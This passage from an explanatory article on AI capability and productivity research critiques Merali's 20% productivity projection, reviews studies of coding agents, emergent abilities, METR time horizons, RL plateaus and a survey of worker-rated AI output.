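| Model alone | 3.3 to 3.7 | 5 to 6 |
| Person with the model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |
| Person alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |

People improved weak drafts by more than half a point and made strong drafts worse, sometimes by well over a point. Merali suggests that people can improve only drafts close to their own standard, and that they bring better drafts down towards it. For example, a consultant editing an excellent memo on a skincare company's public relations crisis might cut the assessment of legal risks because it seems long-winded.

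The pay scheme can't explain the drop to 4.3. A grade of 5 earned the full bonus, so participants had no financial reason to aim for a 6, but anyone with a 6-point draft could have pasted it in unchanged, finished sooner and collected the bonus. Some participants may have hardly used the model or given it only part of the brief. Others may have rewritten good text so that it wouldn't look machine-made, because the lowest-graded submissions went unpaid and evidence of bot use was a typical reason for such a grade. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

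In other settings, people have produced better work with better models. The translators' grades rose with compute even though a person submitted every text. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 162 people to one of six GPT and Claude models. The participants used it to recreate a picture, write a message for a job application and invent funny acronyms. The quality of the results rose steadily with the model's capability. These tasks were much simpler than a consulting memo, and GPT-5 graded the results, so the study doesn't overturn Merali's finding. But the best submission for each task won $10, which gave people a reason to keep improving a draft that was already good.

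The same experiment suggests that people might spoil good drafts because they can't tell a very good draft from a fair one and so edit both. Morabito and colleagues asked participants what they thought of their model before and after using it. Participants' opinions changed according to whether the model had met their expectations and how confident they felt working with it, but the quality of what they had produced made no detectable difference.

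In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants* (2026), people looked for information with models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that could retrieve relevant documents. As with the consultants and analysts, model size mattered much less when a person was involved than when the models worked alone. This was because people added more to the two smaller models. However, people and models together did better than the models alone, so the human contribution was useful in this case.

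If the finding about consultants and analysts holds up, a manager with a strong model may do better to have staff check the model's facts than rewrite its prose. At the furniture supplier, an assistant would verify the $11,490 without editing the covering note.

### From 8% a year to 20% in a decade

Merali also projects that AI will raise US productivity by about 20% over ten years. He starts from a 2024 calculation by the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), the share of those tasks for which AI is worth its cost (23%), the average saving on a task (27%), and labour's share of the costs (57%). The product is about 0.7%.

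The first and last numbers stay as they are. Merali assumes that AI is always worth its cost, which raises the 23% to 100% and multiplies the result by more than four. He then replaces the 27% with 175%. This figure starts from his finding that people with a model earned 81.3% more base pay per minute than people without one. He assumes that working time will go on falling by 8% a year, and takes the fifth year as typical of the decade:

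$$\frac{1.813}{0.92^5} - 1 \approx 1.751, \qquad 0.199 \times 1.751 \times 0.57 \approx 0.199$$

The most serious problem is that Acemoglu's formula takes a cost saving, which can't be more than 100%, and the 175% is a gain in output. A worker who gets 175% more done needs about 64% less time per task, which gives 7.2% in the formula. Even if labour on every exposed task became free, the formula would give only 11.3%. The formula is an approximation for small changes. One standard alternative for large changes keeps each task's share of spending fixed, and it gives about 12% for the same 64% saving, still well short of 20%.

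The starting figure of 81.3% is also doubtful. It comes from dividing a gain of $0.56 a minute by a base of $0.69, which is the regression's value for its reference category. The control group's plain average was $0.98, and the unadjusted gain over that is 50%. Average working time fell by about 6%, which is indistinguishable from no change. Earnings per minute can rise much faster than that because a few very quick workers can pull the average up sharply. Suppose two people each take 30 minutes over a $15 task, each earning $0.50 a minute. If one then takes 5 minutes and the other 50, their average time falls by 8%, but their average earnings more than triple, to $1.65 a minute.

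The table shows how the projection responds to one change at a time, except in the last row.

| Calculation | Productivity gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| As published | 19.9% |
| Plain average of the control group as the base | 14.5% |
| No further progress in models | 9.2% |
| Time saving instead of productivity boost | 7.2% |
| AI worth its cost on only 23% of exposed tasks | 4.6% |
| Plain average as the base, and time saving | 6.4% |

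Extending the 8% trend is a large assumption too. Part of the trend came from training compute growing about sixfold a year, and five more years at that pace would mean roughly 8,000 times as much compute per model. The assumption about costs made sense for short chat tasks. The computation for nearly 1,400 assisted tasks in the translation experiment cost Merali less than a dollar in total, but a single attempt at a GDPx task with Claude Opus 5.5 costs about $51.

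The projection also assumes that none of the gain from adopting AI has happened yet and that every exposed worker will get it. The economics blogger aleximas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that participants in such experiments are prompted to use AI and often have access to training. In a Boston Consulting Group survey, only 36% of workers felt properly trained to use AI.

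Merali thinks 20% may be a lower bound because the projection leaves out new kinds of work and any faster research that AI makes possible. A year earlier, he used the same framework with the translators' results and projected 6.9%. The projection nearly tripled between the two papers, although the measured effect of compute on working time became smaller and less certain.

### From faster coding to finished software

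A company gains little from faster tasks if the time saved is lost before the product is finished. Such losses are easier to find in software because developers leave records at each stage. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used AI tools. It compared each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

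The study covered three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, synchronous agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and asynchronous agents work on a task alone. The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved bundle of changes to the code, and a release is a packaged version for users.

| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
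|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none possible |

Adding up each row gives the headline results of roughly 180% more commits, 50% more projects and 30% more releases. No single group of developers went through the whole increase, because the sums combine estimates for autocomplete users, who adopted their tool in 2022, and agent users, who adopted theirs in 2025. The estimated increase in releases is 29% for users of Anthropic's Claude Code but close to zero for users of GitHub's synchronous agent and OpenAI's Codex.

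Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate that AI output and human effort are strong complements in software, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. Similarly, if a quotation at the furniture supplier takes 30 minutes to draft and 10 to check, a model that makes drafting three times faster cuts the total from 40 minutes to 20. Even if drafting were instant, the 10 minutes of checking would remain, so output could at most quadruple unless checking also became faster.

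These data are observational, and developers may adopt a tool just when they are about to be busy. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on two tools without AI. They found no lasting effect on commits from GitHub's paid subscription and a 23% increase from the packaging tool Docker, compared with 109% for synchronous agents. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the result.

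They also found some evidence that better models matter in ordinary use. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits stabilized while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Autocomplete ran on the same model throughout the study period, and its early users showed no such rise. However, their Claude Code data end about a month after that release, and a newer model was not necessarily trained with more compute.

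Agents have also begun to help at later stages of software development. Synchronous agents had larger effects on commits and requests to merge code than Demirer and colleagues would expect from tools that only write code faster. The gap between code and finished software could therefore narrow as agents do more of the reviewing and testing.

More finished software doesn't guarantee more use. The number of new iPhone and iPad apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025's surge to about 100,000 in April 2026, and Google's app store and Chrome's extension store also grew. But total use of each month's new apps in their first three months didn't rise. The share of new apps in Apple's store with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or users may not find them among so many, and the data aren't sufficient to distinguish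 these explanations. The data also exclude software that companies build for their own staff.

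## Why can a score jump when the underlying skill improves steadily?

Ten times the training compute may cut the time a worker needs for a task by only 5% to 10%, but test scores sometimes rise much more abruptly. Several successively larger versions of a model can do no better than guessing before the next one does well. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and concludes that nobody can predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models.

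A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that emergence might be an artifact of the chosen metric. Exact-match scoring counts a sum with one wrong digit as a complete failure. But *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that the probability models give to each correct token rises smoothly with scale. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) puts the argument more simply by pointing out that if a skill $x$ improves steadily and the test measures $x^n$, a few widely spaced points on the curve will look like a jump.

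Later experiments suggest that both sides were partly right, because scores can jump for several unrelated reasons.

### Chains of steps

If a task has $n$ steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability $p$, the whole task succeeds with probability $p^n$. A price quotation with 20 lines would then be entirely correct 12% of the time if each line is right 90% of the time, 36% at 95% and 82% at 99%. Improving per-line accuracy from 95% to 99% therefore adds nearly twice as many percentage points to the success rate as improving it from 90% to 95%.

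In the table below, the log-odds of success on a single step increase by 1 from each row to the next, so the underlying skill improves steadily.

| Success per step | Task of 20 steps | Task of 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 73.1% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 88.1% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| 95.3% | 37.8% | 0.8% |
| 98.2% | 69.6% | 16.3% |
| 99.3% | 87.4% | 51.1% |
| 99.8% | 95.2% | 78.1% |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost no change in the score while the success rate per step rose from 73% to 95%. Two rows further down the table, the agent would finish half the tasks.

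Measuring single steps would show the steady improvement, so it is a better basis for a forecast. But "mirage" is a misleading word for the jump in this case, because the agent's work becomes useful about as abruptly as the score rises. The manager can't send a client a quotation with one wrong price, even if the other 19 are right.

Steps in real work are rarely independent. An agent that misreads the price list will get many lines wrong at once, so its errors fall in fewer quotations, and more quotations are perfect than if the same number of errors were spread at random. A modest improvement in how well an agent checks its work could also look like a breakthrough. If an agent that gets 90% of lines right starts to catch and correct half of its mistakes, its success rate per line rises to 95%, and the share of 20-line quotations that are perfect triples from 12% to 36%.

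### Grading and test preparation

All-or-nothing grading, as on the office-work test AA-Briefcase, has the same effect even when the parts of a task don't depend on each other. Partial credit smooths such scores out, but a smooth measure isn't necessarily better. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) criticise the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the right answer. Lower is better, and they compare two models that both ignore the question entirely, yet one scores 1.5 and the other half that, 0.75. On questions with four options, for instance, a model averages 1.5 by always giving one option 100%, and 0.75 by giving each option 25%.

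*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) also quotes Du and colleagues' conclusion that abilities appear when the pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, which remains even with continuous metrics. But a tipping point on a test may have little to do with the test's subject, because a model also has to learn the form of the question. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model could complete factual sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 steps to answer multiple-choice questions with a negation. A test made up of negated questions would show a sudden jump long after the model had begun to state facts correctly.

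Practice on test-like questions can make a score jump by teaching a model the answer format. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its final layers and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. They varied the share of MMLU questions and repeated the training 80 times for each share. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero because the models failed to answer in the multiple-choice format. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. Random guessing among four options also gives 25%, so a model can reach that score without knowing any of the subjects.

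A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached a similar level after training on a much smaller share of the MMLU questions. If a developer had trained both models on that smaller share, the larger one would have seemed to gain a new ability, when it had only needed fewer examples to learn the format. The same effect can probably distort scores on tests of paid work. If a developer adds thousands of spreadsheet tasks to the training data, a model's score on a spreadsheet test may jump even if the model understands accounting no better.

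### Luck between training runs

When MMLU questions made up 10% of the mix, some runs stayed near zero accuracy and the others reached at least 25%. The runs differed only in their random seeds, which set things like the starting values of the reset layers. The split persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so all-or-nothing grading can't have caused it.

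The same pattern appeared in small models trained from hundreds of random seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on numbers of 40. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but average accuracy and the share of successful runs rose more gradually. There was also a real minimum size, because models with a single layer never managed the longer sums, however wide they were.

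Developers rarely repeat a large training run, so their charts usually show one run per size. Suppose the chance that a run produces some skill is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. A developer with one run at each size could easily see two failures followed by two successes, and conclude that the skill requires the third size. Another developer using the same method might put the threshold at the second or fourth size.

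### The half-life of an AI agent

Compounding steps may also explain why agents fail more often on long tasks. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has tested agents on software tasks and recorded how long skilled people need for each one. An agent's time horizon is the task duration at which it succeeds half the time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that the results follow from a constant hazard, meaning that every minute of human working time carries the same risk of a fatal mistake:

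$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks that take a person time $t$, and $T_{50}$ is the time horizon, which acts like a half-life. Doubling a task's duration squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

Under the formula, steady growth in the time horizon produces a jump in the agent's chance of completing any particular task. An agent has a 0.4% chance of completing a task eight times as long as its horizon. If the horizon then doubles five times, that chance rises to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and finally 84%.

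A model reaches high reliability on tasks of a given length much later than it reaches 50% success. By the same formula, the horizon for 80% success is about 1/3 of the horizon for 50%. For 99% it is about 1/70, and for 99.9% about 1/700. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's data at the time, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long. Ord judged that his curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's S-shaped curve, with one adjustable number instead of two, but he didn't test this formally.

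People did better on long tasks than the formula predicts. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, from which the formula predicts 6% success at 12 hours, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. This may be because people are better at repairing earlier mistakes, or because the data mix people of different ability, with the most able accounting for most of the successes on long tasks.

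In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. A more flexible curve allows the hazard to fall during a task ($k<1$) or rise ($k>1$):

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}$$

On METR's data, the best-fitting $k$ was below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. For an agent with a 10-hour horizon, lowering $k$ from 1 to 0.6 raises the success rate on 40-hour tasks from 6% to 20% but shortens the 99% horizon from about nine minutes to about half a minute.

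However, the hazard can seem to fall when it is constant, as Ord himself noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the other half. Its average success rate is 29% lower on one-hour tasks than on tasks of zero length, but only 9% lower on nine-hour tasks than on eight-hour tasks, because nearly all the successes on tasks that long come from the easier half. Ruiqi Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that for the curves in common use, success rates at different durations can never rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

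Repeated runs of the same task can help test whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing in the next minute, changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant within tasks, and long tasks are no harder per minute than short ones, the chance that two runs of a task both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on tasks twice as long. Using METR's repeated runs, Ruiqi Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard for any model, and some evidence of a rising one for the strongest. In the newer of METR's two data releases, nine of ten strong models showed a rising hazard, but none did when the analysis included only tasks with measured human times. The method also depends on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation. It is therefore still unclear whether agents become more or less error-prone as a task goes on, and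 how long a task they could complete with 99% reliability.

The time a task takes people can also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. A small gain in skill can therefore raise a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to five hours, takes a much larger gain.

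### Abrupt rises in reinforcement learning

The clearest evidence that a model can acquire an ability abruptly comes from reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses puzzles based on Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Solutions had to be written in a programming language invented for the experiment, so a model couldn't have seen any before. On one type of puzzle, a model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each puzzle.

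Training with a reward only for perfect programs made no progress because there were no successes to reinforce. Partial credit for each test a program passed helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. Sun and colleagues then trained this partly trained model with the pass/fail reward. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then climbed rapidly to nearly 100%. At their standard 768 attempts per step, the plateau lasted almost 350,000 attempts.

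The rise can be so steep because each improvement gives the model more successes to learn from. The model can learn only from groups of attempts that mix successes and failures. With 48 groups of 16 attempts per step, it gets on average less than one such group at a 0.1% success rate, about seven at 1% and about 39 at 10%. Ordinary RL runs follow a gentler S-curve, probably because they start with enough successes to learn from right away.

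Even here, the plateau may not have been as flat as it looked. In log-odds, going from 0.01% to 1% is about as big an improvement as going from 1% to 50%, but on a chart of success rates the first is too small to see. A model could therefore improve steadily for hundreds of steps before anyone noticed.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found a similar abrupt change in small models trained in an artificial world, where they had to learn to switch to another tool after a failure. After about 35 groups with a success, the new behaviour spread across different obstacles and tools. That number applies only to this artificial world and training method, and the largest model had 85 million parameters.

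A plateau isn't always followed by a jump. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that initially produced a target sentence about 3.5% of the time learned to do so reliably after 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to. On a competition mathematics problem, pass/fail rewards raised a model's success rate only from 3.9% to 10.2%, while more finely graded rewards raised it to 92.2%. But on a harder type of Manufactoria puzzle, Sun and colleagues' model never produced a fully correct program, even with partial credit.

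Practice on real software work can also fail to raise scores. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter model that practised on about 280 bugs from real code repositories. Its average reward was about 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at step 146, when the run ended. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test. Changes to the method had stopped the training from collapsing, but they couldn't give the model the successful attempts it needed to learn from.

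Whether a score jumps seems to depend largely on the mix of easy and hard tasks in training. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model that already knows the individual operations and has to learn to chain them together. If a chain is too long, the model almost never completes it at first, so pass/fail rewards give it practically nothing to learn from. When training includes a mix of lengths, the model masters short chains first, which brings slightly longer ones within reach. Progress is steady if the tasks cover a smooth range of difficulty, but large gaps in difficulty cause long plateaus and sudden jumps. In experiments with multiplication, models also progressed steadily when the number of digits increased gradually.

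By this account, an AI assistant that practises on price quotations with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 lines should improve fairly smoothly. If it practises only on quotations with 2 and 32 lines, it may master the short ones and then make no visible progress for a long time. The easier tasks also have to be of the right kind. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, practice on one related type of puzzle prepared the model for the target puzzles, but practice on another type of similar difficulty didn't.

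A score can jump during RL without the reward teaching the model anything new. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) rewarded a model at random, regardless of whether its answers to mathematics problems were right. Four of eight runs still rose from 13.5% to between 59% and 77.5%, while the other four barely moved on average. Since the rewards contained no information about mathematics, the successful runs must have brought out an ability the model already had. Earlier versions of the model improved little in the same experiment. Results varied so much across the eight runs that any single run could have been misleading.

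### Can anyone see a jump coming?

One way to forecast the results of pretraining is in two stages. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a series of small models and used the results to predict a larger model's loss on a task from its size and training data, then its accuracy from that loss. The small models took only 1% of the compute of the two target models, which had 7 and 13 billion parameters. Predictions were worse for tasks on which scores fluctuated more from one saved version of a model to the next.

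A jump in accuracy makes it unreliable to predict accuracy from loss. If every small model scores at chance level, their results don't reveal the loss at which accuracy will start to rise sharply. Lourie and colleagues, who found predictable improvement on only 39% of tasks, also showed that a trend can change with the experimental setup. On a test of common-sense questions, accuracy rose and fell in one team's experiments but followed a clean trend in another's. The two teams had used different model designs and different numbers of answer options, among other things. Even changing the text used to measure loss could reverse which training data seemed better. Carefully chosen metrics remove some but not all of this irregularity, according to *Small-Scale Experiments*.

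Jumps should be easiest to foresee when they occur because a task has many steps that must all succeed, since developers can measure the steps separately. An agent needs about 98.9% reliability per step to complete 80% of 20-step tasks, and developers can track its per-step reliability even while it fails nearly every whole task. This works only if the steps are easy to identify and their errors are roughly independent.

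For reinforcement learning, the most useful number is probably the success rate before practice starts, but a very low rate is hard to measure. A model that fails a task 128 times in a row could still have a success rate as high as 2.3%, which could be enough for practice to work. If the rate is 0.01%, each success takes about 10,000 attempts on average. An attempt at a GDPx task cost $51 with Claude Opus 5.5, so 10,000 attempts would cost about $510,000, excluding grading.

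## Do gains on real work tasks come smoothly or suddenly?

Abrupt rises on one benchmark or in one training run don't show how quickly AI will take over a wider range of paid work. That speed depends a lot on how sharply models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. Suppose a model completes nearly all one-hour tasks and fails nearly all ten-hour tasks. A better model that completes nearly all tasks up to ten hours long would make a whole band of work feasible at about the same time. If success instead falls only slightly between one hour and ten, a better model does slightly better on tasks of every length.

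The research group MIT FutureTech calls these patterns crashing waves and rising tides. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 60,000 worker ratings of AI output and found a rising tide. They think METR's time-horizon chart, the best-known chart of AI progress, looks more like a crashing wave, though METR doesn't use the term.

### How METR measures time horizons

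METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has instructions and a program that scores the result. To find a task's duration, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the 228 tasks had no usable time from this method, so METR used an expert's estimate.

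An AI agent then makes six independent attempts at each task. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of the duration $t$ rises:

$$\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

The time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against comparing agents with experienced employees. The professionals did not know the projects beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

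*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper, gave OpenAI's o3 a time horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. The pace has probably increased since 2024. A forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, uses data from January 2026 to estimate that horizons are growing about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months or so), up from about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling about every 7.6 months).

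In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, twice as long as GPT-5.2's two months earlier. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 66 hours, so it isn't clear that this was a sudden leap. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that its figures for how long those tasks take humans are more often guesses. Opus 4.6 also solved some of the hardest tasks. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to put an upper limit on its horizon, so it can't tell a 15-hour model from a 50-hour one with much confidence. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to the chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

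METR has since extended its tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, they designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful.

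Longer tasks therefore solve only part of the problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that automatically scored tasks leave little room for value judgments, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other agents. He also argues that the human times come from a sample of people that is too small and too biased. METR acknowledges many of the differences between its tasks and real work, and has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends in other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, but very different horizons. A 12-hour horizon on software tasks therefore can't be assumed to apply to law or accounting.

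### What the workers rated

Mertens and colleagues cover far more occupations. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupational tasks, and had GPT-4 pick the tasks where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote short scenarios for these tasks. The published data cover 6,648 tasks and 12,078 scenarios, with answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

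The raters had at least six months of experience in the occupation and didn't know the answers came from AI. Each saw five models' answers to one scenario and scored them from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would view them. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements and the manager could use it without edits. An 8 means it is as good as an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person. The median was 2.75 hours, and a tenth of the estimates were 25 hours or more.

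Across all models, 60% of answers scored at least 7, about 50% scored at least 8, and 27% scored 9. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. At the minimum standard, each tenfold increase in task duration lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, which would reduce a 60% success rate by less than seven percentage points.

The slope varied between groups of occupations. It was −0.14 for office and administrative support and −0.34 for architecture and engineering. In 11 of the 22 groups it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although some of these groups were small. Legal work had the lowest success rate, at 49.8%. It had only 600 ratings, so its slope could be as steep as the average or have the opposite sign.

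### Two slopes and two doubling times

When Mertens and colleagues refitted METR's original data, they got a slope of −1.08, four times as steep as the slope from their own data. The difference may be even larger for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which implies a slope of about −2.3. The refitted slope is probably flatter because it pools weak and strong models. The table starts from a task on which a model has a 50% success rate.

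| Slope per tenfold duration | Success on a task 10 times as long | Success on a task 100 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| −0.27 (workers' ratings) | 43% | 37% |
| −1.08 (METR's data, refitted) | 25% | 10% |
| −2.3 (METR's horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 9% | 1% |

If an assistant at the furniture supplier gets half of its quotations accepted on jobs that take a person 40 minutes, the flat slope implies that it would succeed on 43% of tenders that take a person nearly seven hours. The steepest slope implies that it would succeed on fewer than 10% of those tenders.

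The slope also affects the doubling time, because it determines how much better a model must get before it can handle tasks twice as long. If log-odds rise by $\delta$ a year and fall by $\beta$ for every tenfold increase in duration, then

$$\text{doubling time in years} = \frac{\beta \log_{10} 2}{\delta}$$

For the best models of each quarter, Mertens and colleagues estimate a yearly improvement $\delta$ of 0.411 and a slope $\beta$ of 0.308, which gives a doubling time of 0.226 years, or 2.7 months. With the same yearly improvement, the doubling time would be 9.5 months at METR's slope of 1.08 and about 20 months at a slope of 2.3.

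If success hardly depends on a task's duration, even a tiny improvement lets a model match its old success rate on much longer tasks. So a doubling time of 2.7 months doesn't mean that AI is improving faster at office work than at METR's software tasks, where the doubling time is between four and seven months. Mertens and colleagues make this point and prefer to measure progress by the success rate. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate rose by about 8 to 10 percentage points a year. On 90-minute tasks, it went from 60% to just over 70%.

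Time horizons aren't very useful when the slope is this flat. On the same trend, the best models of late summer 2025 had an 80% horizon of less than five minutes and a 50% horizon of well over 1,000 hours, which is far longer than nearly all the tasks in the survey. The horizon's doubling time can also give the wrong impression about quality. It is shortest, at 1.6 months, for work that is better than an average worker's, but the failure rate at that standard takes 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve, compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years at the minimum standard.

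### Newer models and larger models

Mertens and colleagues also compared large models with small ones, and models from 2025 with older ones. They defined large models as those with more than 100 billion parameters, using estimates where the developer hasn't published the number. The success rates below come from their regressions.

| Models | 10-minute task | 100-minute task | 1,000-minute task |
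|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 63% | 58% | 52% |
| Large | 73% | 66% | 58% |
| Released in 2023–24 | 63% | 56% | 49% |
| Released in 2025 | 71% | 65% | 59% |

Large models beat small ones by almost 10 points on 10-minute tasks but by about 6 points on tasks of nearly 17 hours. Newer models beat older ones by 8 or 9 points at every duration. Both patterns held when the regression included both size and release date, so the newer models' gains on long tasks don't come only from being larger.

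Mertens and colleagues suggest that a model that is good at the parts of a long task may still need additional training, such as reinforcement learning, to learn how to combine them. The timing fits, since many 2025 models had much more reinforcement learning than their predecessors. But they also had better data and often reasoned for longer before answering, and the survey can't separate these causes. Developers still have some reason to doubt that a bigger model alone will do much for long tasks.

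Newer models raise the whole curve in METR's data, as they do in the survey. Nguyen and Fithian found that, by 11 of 12 measures, a single slope shared by all models predicted success on unseen tasks better than a separate slope for each model. The steepness of the curve differs between the two sources.

Even METR's curve is steeper in some places than in others. Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where progress looks like a rising tide. They see no reason to assume the relationship will stay roughly linear for tasks longer than those in METR's suite. The curve could flatten or steepen again at 100 hours, and a straight-line fit wouldn't show the change.

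### How far to trust the flat slope

Task selection is one of several features of the survey that could make success seem less dependent on task duration than it is. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to remove more than a third of O\*NET's tasks as offering too little benefit from AI, and GPT-5 to filter out scenarios that needed anything except a text answer. They reply that they make no claim about the excluded work, and that their 10% threshold for benefit is much looser than the 50% used in earlier research. Selection probably raises the success rate more than it flattens the slope of success against duration. It would do both if models would have failed the long tasks that GPT-4 removed.

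The scenarios are a bigger concern, because GPT-5 had to fit all the necessary information into about 150 words, whether the task took ten minutes or a week. Preparing a tender to furnish an office building might take 25 hours because someone has to measure rooms, call suppliers and find out what the client wants. If the scenario already contains the results of that work, the model only has to write up the offer, but a rater may still estimate 25 hours. Mertens and colleagues kept only scenarios that raters considered realistic and representative, but that doesn't show whether the estimated hours are for the part of the task that the model did. They acknowledge that the survey leaves out work with files, software and repeated conversations. Agents that have to find the information themselves, among thousands of files, still score very low.

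Models also had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Mertens and colleagues argue that this limit rarely mattered, because 84% of answers were under 600 words, and that if it did lower scores, it would lower them most on long tasks and make the slope steeper. But the instructions also asked for shorter answers where possible, so the word counts don't show how much models would have written without a limit. The limit could also make long tasks easier if raters accept a good 600-word summary in place of a 30-page report.

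The task durations are also a problem, because they are raters' guesses. Random errors in them flatten the slope by putting some short tasks among the long ones and vice versa. Mertens and colleagues simulated this and found that turning a slope of −1.08 into −0.27 would require a median error of a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausible. However, they appear to have treated the raters' estimates as the true durations and added further errors to them, when the estimates already contained the raters' errors. For the slope to shrink to a quarter, error has to account for about three quarters of the variance in the logarithm of the estimates. Given the spread of durations in the survey, this requires a median error of only about a factor of 2.5. That is still large, but it seems quite possible for people guessing from a 150-word description.

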